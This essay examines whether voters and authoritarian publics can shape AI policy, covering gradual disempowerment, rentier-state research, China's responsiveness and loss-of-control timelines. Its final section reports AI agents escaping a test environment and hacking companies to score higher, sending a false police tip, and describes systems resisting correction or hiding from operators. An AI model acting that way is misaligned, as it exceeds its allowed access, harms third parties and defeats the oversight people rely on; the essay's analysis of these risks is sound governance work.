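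2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes businesses and governments to use it. People then lose the influence they had because others needed them.
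4. Where a business or government already gains from harming people, AI can help it do so more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on changing laws and public attitudes, which helps them grow richer still.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and some may be unable to meet their basic needs.

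On this view, elections have worked partly because governments needed their citizens for more than votes. A government that taxes wages gains by educating people and keeping them healthy. It also depends on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

Voters might not notice their votes coming to count for less. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become richer while AI systems took over more decisions about hiring, investment and even the drafting of laws. Voters seldom punish a government when they are getting richer. In a worse scenario, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

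*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios such as this one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash, a chip shortage or a successful law could interrupt it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) takes a similar danger seriously but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. He thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

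### Would governments behave like oil states?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to life in countries that depend on oil. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, and so has less need to tax its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich governments have.

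Oil-rich governments have treated their people very differently. Autocrats ruled both Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. AI surveillance could make revolts easier to prevent.

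*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale of democracy. Exports of food and other farm goods, whose production employs many more people, had no such effect.

Ross also found that countries were more democratic when their governments raised more revenue from personal and corporate taxes, though this effect disappeared within two or three years. Because his measure combined the two kinds of tax, it can't show what would happen if a government replaced taxes on wages with taxes on AI companies.

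Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no sign that reliance on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Ross's own estimate was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the effect began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, but governments then seized control of those profits. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Other researchers who have since reanalysed the data disagree about whether this result holds. If it does, a government that took a large share of AI profits might depend less on its voters. But companies allowed to keep those profits would have more money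 to spend on influencing the government.

Most of this research is about why dictatorships last, so it offers little evidence on whether established democracies would decay. Ross saw no harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the US. His model also predicts less damage in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

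Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large new source of revenue. It had long been a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969. But most Norwegians went on working outside the oil industry and paying taxes, and no democracy has yet faced a situation where most of its citizens' work has lost its value.

### Did people get the vote because governments needed them?

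Governments often gave people the vote when they needed soldiers or feared a revolution. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 47 extensions of the vote to more men since the Napoleonic Wars. Countries with conscription were more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars. Conscription did not make countries more democratic in other ways.

Aidt and Jensen (2014) found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote when revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made a revolt at home seem more likely. Autonomous weapons and better surveillance could reduce a government's need for soldiers and its fear of revolt.

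Taking the vote away from people is harder than refusing to grant it, because people who already have it can use it to defend themselves. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the US did so in 1973, and neither country took the vote from the men it no longer needed as conscripts. But both still needed those men's taxes and labour. AI could remove several of these needs at once.

### Fear of losing investment

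A government may hold back from regulating AI long before AI replaces most workers. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in politics and is not just one interest group among equals. Governments depend on companies to invest and create jobs, so officials avoid policies that might discourage investment or hiring, even without lobbying.

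Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses the example of Tesla's car factory in Grünheide, in the German state of Brandenburg. In February 2024, residents of Grünheide voted against expanding the factory. The vote was advisory, and three months later the local council approved a reduced version of the plan.

Critics of Lindblom think business has less of an advantage than he claimed. An article in The Public Interest describes their view that the power of business rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy and the strength of rival groups. The governors of New York and Texas paused permits for data centres in 2026 despite the investment they bring, which fits this view.

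Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a mathematical model to find out when governments have to fear losing investment. In the model, once the right taxes and transfers are in force, a government can divide income between workers and owners almost any way it likes and companies will still invest. But if investors expect such a policy, they invest less until it takes effect.

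AI rules could have the same problem. Suppose Congress passed a law in 2027 that limited the training of large models from 2029. Investors might cancel data centres at once, and voters would then see the job losses before the 2028 election, but the law would not protect them until after it. Companies might also rush to train models before the deadline. A short gap between passing a law and enforcing it would reduce both risks but give companies less time to prepare.

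Voters who want slower AI development would see some of the lost investment as a success, but their representatives would still have to answer to people who lost their jobs.

### When voters have something to lose

Voters could oppose restrictions on AI even while politicians still listen to them closely, and a government that left AI alone would then be doing what voters wanted. This could happen much sooner than the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it only requires people to fear for a pension, a job or a service they use every day.

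Technology companies already benefit from this kind of dependence. Culpepper and Thelen (2020) call it *platform power* in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* They argue that policymakers defer to companies such as Amazon, Uber and Google because huge numbers of people rely on their services, and a politician who threatens a service risks angering its users.

Companies can also ask their users for help. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* describes how Uber and Google did this to fight proposed rules. Uber won its vote in California. Google was less successful in Australia, where it campaigned against a bill that would make it pay for news and threatened to withdraw its search engine. Parliament passed an amended version in February 2021, and Google did not withdraw.

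The Australian case suggests that dependence is weaker when a threat is hard to believe or when users have alternatives. People could switch between AI assistants if a rule affected only one company. A rule that applied to every company might anger all their users at once.

Dependence also grows as people lose the skills to manage without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. If a hospital stopped training people to read scans, it could not easily go back to human readers after a ban on AI. Its patients would have good reason to oppose the ban, whatever they thought of AI.

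### How much does the US depend on AI now?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Business investment grew at 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%.

Economists disagree about how much of this growth to credit to AI. Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts AI's share at around a third.

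The net figure may be much smaller, because the US imports much of the equipment. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs many American workers.

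Share prices probably connect more Americans to AI than construction jobs do. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributes strong consumer spending largely to gains in the stock market. In late 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Anyone with a pension fund that tracks the index owns part of them.

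Suppose a pension fund keeps 40% of its money in such an index and those seven companies lose half their value. The fund would lose about 7% (0.4 × ⅓ × 0.5). That would hurt, but most funds could recover. A wider market crash would cost them more. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold, so the typical voter has much less at stake than the size of the market suggests.

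The US federal government still gets most of its revenue from taxing people. In fiscal year 2024, about half came from personal income tax, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income tax. Most of the personal income tax comes from wages, though some falls on investment gains. The US is therefore far from the rentier state that Drago and Laine describe.

Some local governments already depend heavily on the AI industry. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Yet in March 2025 the county's elected supervisors ended automatic approval for new ones. The county still collects taxes on existing data centres, so officials could limit growth without giving up that revenue. Voters elsewhere might likewise accept limits on more capable AI if they could keep today's services.

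Government reliance on AI is harder to measure. Federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. But the total counts a tool that summarises meetings the same as one that helps decide who receives benefits. A more useful list would record which services would stop if the AI stopped working, and how long it would take staff to take over the work.

### What would a sudden restriction cost?

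The cost would depend on what the government stopped. A ban on training more capable models would mainly hurt developers, their investors and companies that build or equip data centres. Switching off systems already in use would also affect the businesses and public services that rely on them.

AI's contribution to growth can be a misleading guide to this cost, because it measures the change in spending from one year to the next. In a hypothetical economy of $30 trillion, AI investment that rises from $500 billion to $800 billion adds one percentage point to growth. If it then stays at $800 billion, it adds nothing. If a ban ended it, the economy would lose about 2.7% of its output, less whatever had been spent on imported equipment. A gradual slowdown would therefore be much easier for voters to accept than a sudden stop.

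Shareholders would probably bear the largest losses at first, and they might then spend less in shops and restaurants. Construction workers would lose too, as would towns that expected tax revenue. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose orders, but their workers cannot vote in American elections.

Other people would gain from a slower AI boom, which could make computers cheaper and free workers to build houses. Baker reports that some businesses can't find construction workers because of the boom, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, also says that data centres have squeezed out home building.

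The people who lost money would notice immediately, while a family that later found a cheaper house might never connect it with AI policy. Baker also thinks AI shares are in a bubble. If they crashed soon after Congress passed a law, voters might blame the law for losses that would have happened anyway.

The 2026 election gives some reason to doubt that AI-led growth has made voters protective of the industry. The government published the strong growth figures five days before the vote. Rainey describes Trump praising them on the way to a rally in South Carolina. Voters there then elected Annie Andrews, who had campaigned against data centres. Prices probably mattered more to most voters than the growth rate, but if voters had felt that their own prosperity depended on AI, campaigning against data centres should have been riskier.

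### Why politicians might still listen

People can have political power without being economically useful. Most Americans over 65 have stopped working, and many receive more from the federal government each year than they pay in tax. Both parties still promise to protect their pensions, because older people vote in large numbers. Legal rights also help, because a politician who loses an election has to leave office even if AI companies pay all the taxes.

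Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live among workers whom the government needs, and that laws depend on people to enforce them. If AI systems did most police and court work, officials who ignored an election might meet less resistance. This makes human control of the police, army and election offices especially important, even if AI could do the work more cheaply.

Company owners and officials are voters too, and a loss of control over AI would harm them along with everyone else. They have more reason to prevent it than to share their profits. But each company may want to continue developing AI while its rivals stop, and some owners may not believe in the danger.

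Hardship could also make people more determined to vote. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that higher unemployment increased turnout in American elections. But Steven Rosenstone had found in 1982 that people in economic trouble were less likely to vote. Mass unemployment caused by AI would differ from an ordinary recession, because people would have an obvious industry to blame and less hope of getting their old jobs back. They might demand limits on AI, or they might demand only an income, which a government could provide without restricting AI.

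### Sharing the income from AI

Most proposed remedies try to give people money or influence that doesn't depend on their work.

| Remedy | What it could help with | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies for everyone | People keep an income if wages fall | They lose money if the government restricts AI |
| Taxes on AI profits, paid out to the public | Poverty and inequality | The government depends more on AI companies, and people depend more on the government |
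| Rules that keep people in charge of important decisions | Human control of courts, police and large companies | Companies gain by evading the rules, and other countries may not adopt them |
| Regular measurement of how much AI decides | Voters and officials can notice a gradual change | Somebody still has to act on the results |

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can move the problem from the economy to the state. If people live on government payments, the government has power over them, and they rely more on elections to influence it.

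Alaska's experience is somewhat reassuring, because voters there defended an income they did not have to work for. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising larger payments. But the dividend also gives Alaskans a reason to want more drilling, and a dividend from AI could make voters reluctant to slow AI down.

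A government could reduce this conflict by investing AI taxes the way Norway invests its oil revenue. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, so its value doesn't depend mainly on Norwegian oil. A fund built on AI taxes could likewise buy farmland, housing and shares in other industries. Voters could then restrict AI without losing most of their income. The fund would offer less protection if AI came to dominate the whole economy, so a government would do better to start it early.

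Governments can also make restrictions less disruptive by maintaining their ability to work without AI. Hospitals already practise for computer failures, and public agencies could practise for the loss of AI while keeping enough trained staff to take over. This would cost money every year, and a finance minister looking for savings might see those staff as waste. But voters would have less to fear from a law requiring a dangerous system to be switched off.

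## Does public opinion limit AI policy where elections are not free?

Rulers who cannot lose an election still have reasons to care what people think. Public anger has stopped several factories in China and probably helped produce rules on how companies use algorithms and personal data. There is little sign that it shapes Chinese policy on the most advanced AI.

### Why rulers listen

Authoritarian rulers pay attention to public opinion partly because they fear protest. A march about pollution in one town can spread to other towns or attract people with different complaints. Using force may make it grow, so rulers often lose less by giving in early.

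Leaders who do not face free elections also need information, and the local officials they depend on would rather hide their failures. Citizens' complaints can reveal which officials take bribes or let a factory poison a river. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in 2013 that this is one reason China's leaders tolerate small protests over local grievances.

A third reason is legitimacy, or people's belief that the government deserves to rule. The Chinese Communist Party justifies its power largely by pointing to rising living standards and national strength. AI could support that claim by making the country richer, or damage it by putting millions of people out of work.

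### How Chinese officials respond to pressure

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested how pressure affected 2,103 Chinese county governments. They posted online requests for help in getting state income support. In some, the writer added that they and others might organise if nothing happened. In others, the writer threatened to complain to higher officials or mentioned being a loyal Party member.

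About a third of the counties answered the plain request. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* shows how the replies differed. It gives lower response rates, probably because it also counts counties where the researchers could not post a request.

| What the writer added | Any reply | Public reply | Reply with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
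| Nothing | 23.2% | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| A threat of collective action | 30.8% | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| A threat to tell higher officials | 30.0% | 19.1% | 16.9% |
| A claim of Party loyalty | 26.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% |

Threatening collective action raised the reply rate by about a third. It increased public replies by 8 percentage points, twice as much as threatening to tell higher officials did, perhaps because officials wanted other potential protesters to see an answer. Jinwen Wu notes in a replication of the study that party loyalty made no statistically significant difference.

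Replying on a website is a much smaller step than changing policy, and the writer was asking about a benefit that already existed. Even a helpful response can be a form of control. Jennifer Pan argued in her later book *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that local officials direct income support to people they consider potential troublemakers, then use the contact to watch them.

China's censors are similarly concerned with organised action. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. They compared the share of posts deleted during a burst of discussion with the share deleted on the same subject at other times. According to figures that Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship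 software, took from the study, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events that could lead to collective action and fell by 1 point for government policies. Even vitriolic criticism of leaders was no more likely to be deleted than other posts.

Later researchers have questioned how tolerant the censors were. *Dilemma of Criticism* sets out a rival explanation, that censors remove news that threatens the regime's legitimacy even if nobody is likely to protest. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism in the 2013 data came from consultations in which the government had asked for comments, which would make censors look more lenient than they usually are. The posts also predate a September 2013 ruling by China's highest court that people could be imprisoned for a false and defamatory post shared 500 times.

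### Factories and genetically modified food

Chinese protesters have had their clearest successes against specific industrial projects. In 2007 thousands of people marched in Xiamen against a planned plant for paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester. In July 2013 officials in Jiangmen cancelled a nuclear-fuel complex worth about $6 billion the day after hundreds of people marched against it. In August 2016 Lianyungang suspended its bid to host a nuclear-fuel reprocessing plant after several days of protest. Public opinion almost certainly caused these reversals, since the local governments had promoted the projects until people objected.

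But national policy hardly changed. China went on building nuclear reactors, and the company behind the Xiamen plant built it in another city in the same province, where there were explosions at the plant in 2013 and 2015. Like a US town that bans data centres, a Chinese city could refuse a project without stopping the industry.

Officials hesitated much longer over GM food. In 2009 the agriculture ministry certified two types of GM rice as safe, but it never let farmers grow them commercially. In a survey of 2,063 people that Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker published in 2018, 47% had a negative view of GM food and 12% a positive one. About 14% thought it was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China.

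Public suspicion made approving the rice risky, but it also suited leaders who had their own doubts. President Xi Jinping said in 2013 that foreign companies must not dominate the market for GM crops. By the end of 2023 the ministry had licensed 26 companies to produce or sell GM maize and soya seed. By then Chinese companies had developed their own seeds, and the government was more worried about relying on imported food. The approvals seem to have followed the leaders' priorities more closely than any change in public opinion.

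### Delivery apps, face recognition and robotaxis

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article spread widely online. In July 2021 regulators told the companies to ease the deadlines and pay riders at least the local minimum wage, and rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022.

The government was already curbing large technology companies, and had fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021. Public anger on the riders' behalf therefore suited the leadership, though it may have drawn regulators' attention to delivery apps in particular. The government addressed some of the riders' complaints but prevented them from forming a group that could make further demands. In February 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who ran online groups where thousands of riders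 helped each other and discussed strikes.

Face recognition followed a similar course. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that required visitors to scan their faces, and the case got national attention. China's highest court restricted businesses' use of face recognition in 2021, and since June 2025 businesses have generally had to offer people another way to prove their identity. Complaints probably helped bring about these limits on businesses, but the rules leave the police largely free to use the technology.

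Drivers who complained about robotaxis have achieved less. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the city to limit Baidu's driverless cars because they were taking work from ordinary drivers, but Baidu kept expanding there. On March 31, 2026, many of its cars stopped in the middle of the road, and Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, links a national freeze on new robotaxi permits to the incident. Authorities resumed issuing permits in July, San Vicente reported for Numerama.

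The breakdown led to a suspension of Wuhan's robotaxi service within days, which the drivers' complaints had not achieved in nearly two years. Some residents wanted the cars back, according to Wang's *After 60 days out of action, Wuhan people call for the robotaxis* (2026), so officials who sided with the drivers would have disappointed passengers. Service returned to parts of the suburbs in August. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish its investigation's findings, but Baidu had still not disclosed the cause when FintecDaily (2026) reported the restart in September.

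### What Chinese people say about AI

In most surveys, Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* gives results from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes another KPMG result from *The New York Times*.

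| What respondents said | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more good than harm (Stanford) | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (KPMG) | 69% | 35% |
| They intentionally use AI at work (Queensland and KPMG) | 88% | 48% |

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) reports on a survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85% still wanted the government to regulate it. They worried most about surveillance, and ranked AI as the least likely of the listed threats to cause human extinction. Such students may become officials or engineers, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

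In a survey by Fudan University and the technology company Tencent, 62% of workers feared being replaced by someone who understood AI better (Liu 2026, *Will AI take our jobs?*). Asterisk argues that memories of the 1990s make it hard to tell enthusiasm for AI from fear of it. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that the only protection was to adapt faster than others. Someone who rushes to learn AI for this reason may sincerely call it beneficial and still fear its effects.

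Fear of the authorities can also distort answers. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues measured this in 2024 with *list experiments*, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If they agree with 2.6 statements on average and the others with 2.0, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one. Over 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when the researchers asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in the list experiments.

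Criticising a chatbot is much safer than criticising the Party, so people probably answer questions about AI more honestly than questions about the Party. But AI is a national priority, and the state news agency has promoted the 69% figure in *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), which shows people what answers the government prefers. Answers about whether the state uses AI too much would be the hardest to trust.

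### The official turn of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *China will accelerate comprehensive AI legislation* (2026) reports that she also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China has no national AI law yet, although the cabinet planned to send a draft to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024.

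A government without free elections can delay for years, as elected governments can, but it can also act quickly when it wants to. China proposed rules for public chatbots in April 2023, and they took effect that August. Much of their content concerned what chatbots could say about politics.

Two weeks after Wang's announcement, the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance* (2026) on its website. The essay calls for human control of AI and safety limits that nobody may cross, but also for room to experiment. A shorter version, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human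 survival. According to a November post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

*Qiushi*'s website had already discussed the danger in July, when it responded to OpenAI models breaking out of a restricted test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?*, Zhong (2026) called loss of control a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach, but insisted that countries should keep developing AI.

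These warnings probably stem more from experts and foreign events than from the Chinese public. Leading scientists and policy advisers built China's main AI safety body (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers were already preparing for such risks. The students ranked AI low as an extinction threat, so their answers show no sign of popular pressure on this point. Officials may also want foreign governments to see China as a responsible power.

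Public worry seems to matter more for jobs. *China's AI rise* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, describes efforts to expand social support as robots spread. Such support could reduce discontent but would not limit how capable AI becomes. Still, many Chinese people want regulation, so leaders would probably meet little public resistance if they decided on strict safety rules.

### The United Arab Emirates

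Public opinion has even less influence in the United Arab Emirates, where AI is a state project. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017. The president's brother, who is also the national security adviser, chairs its leading AI company, G42. Abu Dhabi plans a data-centre campus of up to five gigawatts, 200 times the limit that several Ohio towns voted for.

Only about a tenth of the United Arab Emirates' population are citizens. The rulers select the voters who elect half of the Federal National Council, which can only give advice. Foreign workers can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs, so those displaced by AI might have to leave the country before they could protest. Oil money also lets the rulers pay for AI without asking taxpayers.

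American voters can still influence the Emirati project, because it relies on American chips and the US government decides whether to license their export. If voters made the government tighten those licences, they could slow the campus, which the people living near it cannot do.

### Does surveillance let rulers stop listening?

AI could weaken each of the reasons authoritarian governments have to listen to the public. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more face-recognition technology after protests, and that the purchases made later protests less likely. In 2021 Xu Xu found that Chinese counties with new digital surveillance systems arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. A government that can identify its likely opponents may arrest them instead of improving life for everyone.

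Surveillance through cameras and phone tracking did not stop people in many Chinese cities from protesting against Covid lockdowns in November 2022. Police later used phone data to find some of the protesters, but on December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions. Protest was not the only cause, since the virus was already spreading and the lockdowns were expensive.

Better surveillance may also leave leaders less informed. Cameras can show who attended a march but not whether a policy is failing, and people who know that the state is watching may stop complaining. Leaders would then lose one possible warning that officials were handing too much authority to AI.

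### Would rivals carry on if democracies slowed down?

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that if voters in democracies restrict AI, they will only hand the lead to governments that voters cannot restrain. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026. He dismissed fears of extinction and said the United States was about a year ahead of China, according to Jordan Mills's *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (2026).

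Good evidence suggests that China's leaders do not want to slow AI development. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Asterisk notes that official Chinese history often repeats the lesson that countries that fall behind get beaten. If American companies stopped developing AI for several years, Chinese leaders would have strong military and economic reasons to continue.

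But rulers who do not face free elections still care about losing control. China's ruling party does not tolerate an independent group of delivery riders, so it has good reason to fear an AI system that ignores its orders. Thorbecke also reports that China's AI safety framework warns that AI may begin to speed up its own development. Chinese regulators have restricted powerful companies and halted new robotaxi permits, but giving up a lead in AI would be much harder.

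The lead a country loses by being cautious also depends on how long it stays cautious. Suppose the US is 12 months ahead and a rival keeps working at full speed. A single three-month delay for safety tests leaves the US 9 months ahead. If American companies work at half speed instead, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and the rival catches up after two years. The rival might take longer if it had been copying American methods or could not get enough chips. China has far less AI computing power than the US.

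Soviet leaders faced no free elections, yet in 1963 they agreed with the US and Britain to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect them. They also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. An AI agreement would be more like the biological weapons ban unless inspectors could find out what a data centre was training.

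Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that governments should take warnings about AI seriously without using them to escalate rivalry with Beijing. Voters could demand rules that account for the rivalry, such as domestic safety tests now and a longer slowdown only if China accepts one that inspectors can verify. Chinese leaders could accept such a slowdown, and later abandon it, without facing a free election or a contested vote in parliament.

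## Could democratic control act in time during a loss of control?

A slowdown, whether or not China joined it, could prevent a loss of control only if people imposed it while they could still correct or stop AI systems. Voters could do the most at the start, when the evidence of danger would be weakest.

### Voters' options in four phases

A loss of control might go through four phases: early warnings, growing reliance, contested control and lost control. The phases could overlap, since an AI company may depend on AI for most of its research while hospitals still hardly use it.

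During *early warnings*, AI systems do things their developers did not want, but people can still switch them off, as in the incidents of summer 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) adds that Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department and that Google's Gemini hacked several companies. In this phase, voters still have all their usual options, such as electing legislators who will require testing and create a regulator before anyone has to order a shutdown.

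During *growing reliance*, companies and governments hand more decisions to AI, and stopping it becomes more expensive. Voters can still choose a government that limits AI, though officials may listen to them less, as predicted in the gradual disempowerment argument. The most useful demands would keep later choices open, for example by retaining enough trained staff to take over from AI.

*Contested control* begins when some AI systems resist correction or hide from their operators, while people still control power stations, chip factories and armies. If it lasted only days or weeks, voters would mainly affect how far officials were willing to use their existing powers. Shutting down large data centres could interrupt banking and hospital services, and a government would probably act sooner if it expected the public to accept the disruption.

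Once humans have lost control of AI systems, elections could continue, but no winner could switch the systems off. People might not notice the loss of control, especially if the systems still did most of what they were asked.

### How soon could this happen?

American voters would have almost no time to act in the best-known scenario that gives specific dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company whose AI takes over most of its research during 2027. That October, someone leaks evidence that the newest model may be working against its makers. The leak causes public outrage, but the next national election is 13 months away, and a small committee of company and government officials decides whether to keep using the model. In the "race" ending they keep using it and AI eventually wipes out humanity, while in the "slowdown" ending they replace it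 with safer models.

The forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

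In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

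This forecast deserves attention but not much confidence. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, so the model was badly wrong once and could be wrong again. The new estimate also relies heavily on data from one company.

Other accounts describe slower change. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) spreads it over fifteen years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses and institutions would take decades to absorb AI.

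| Forecast | What it dates | When | Regular US national elections before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, overall judgment | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | None |
| The same update, extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 | None |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, at 65% of the scenario's pace | Rise from automated coding to superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029 | One, partway through |
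| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy | Decades | Five per decade |

A superhuman AI researcher could make the later phases much shorter, though its arrival would not itself be a loss of control. If the earliest date is right, Americans have already elected the Congress that will have to deal with it.

Voters may also think they have more time than they do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) had underestimated it most.

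### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody at the time could have justified strict controls by predicting what cars would do to cities, and cities later came to depend on cars so heavily that they could hardly function without them.

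The first half of the *Collingridge dilemma*, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, fits AI less well than it fit cars. Researchers described loss of control years before the incidents of 2026, and those incidents came while most of the economy could still manage without AI. But legislators can't tell from the hacking of a company how strict a law needs to be. The second half, that a technology is hard to control by the time its harms are clear, fits AI better because the industry may grow several-fold between elections.

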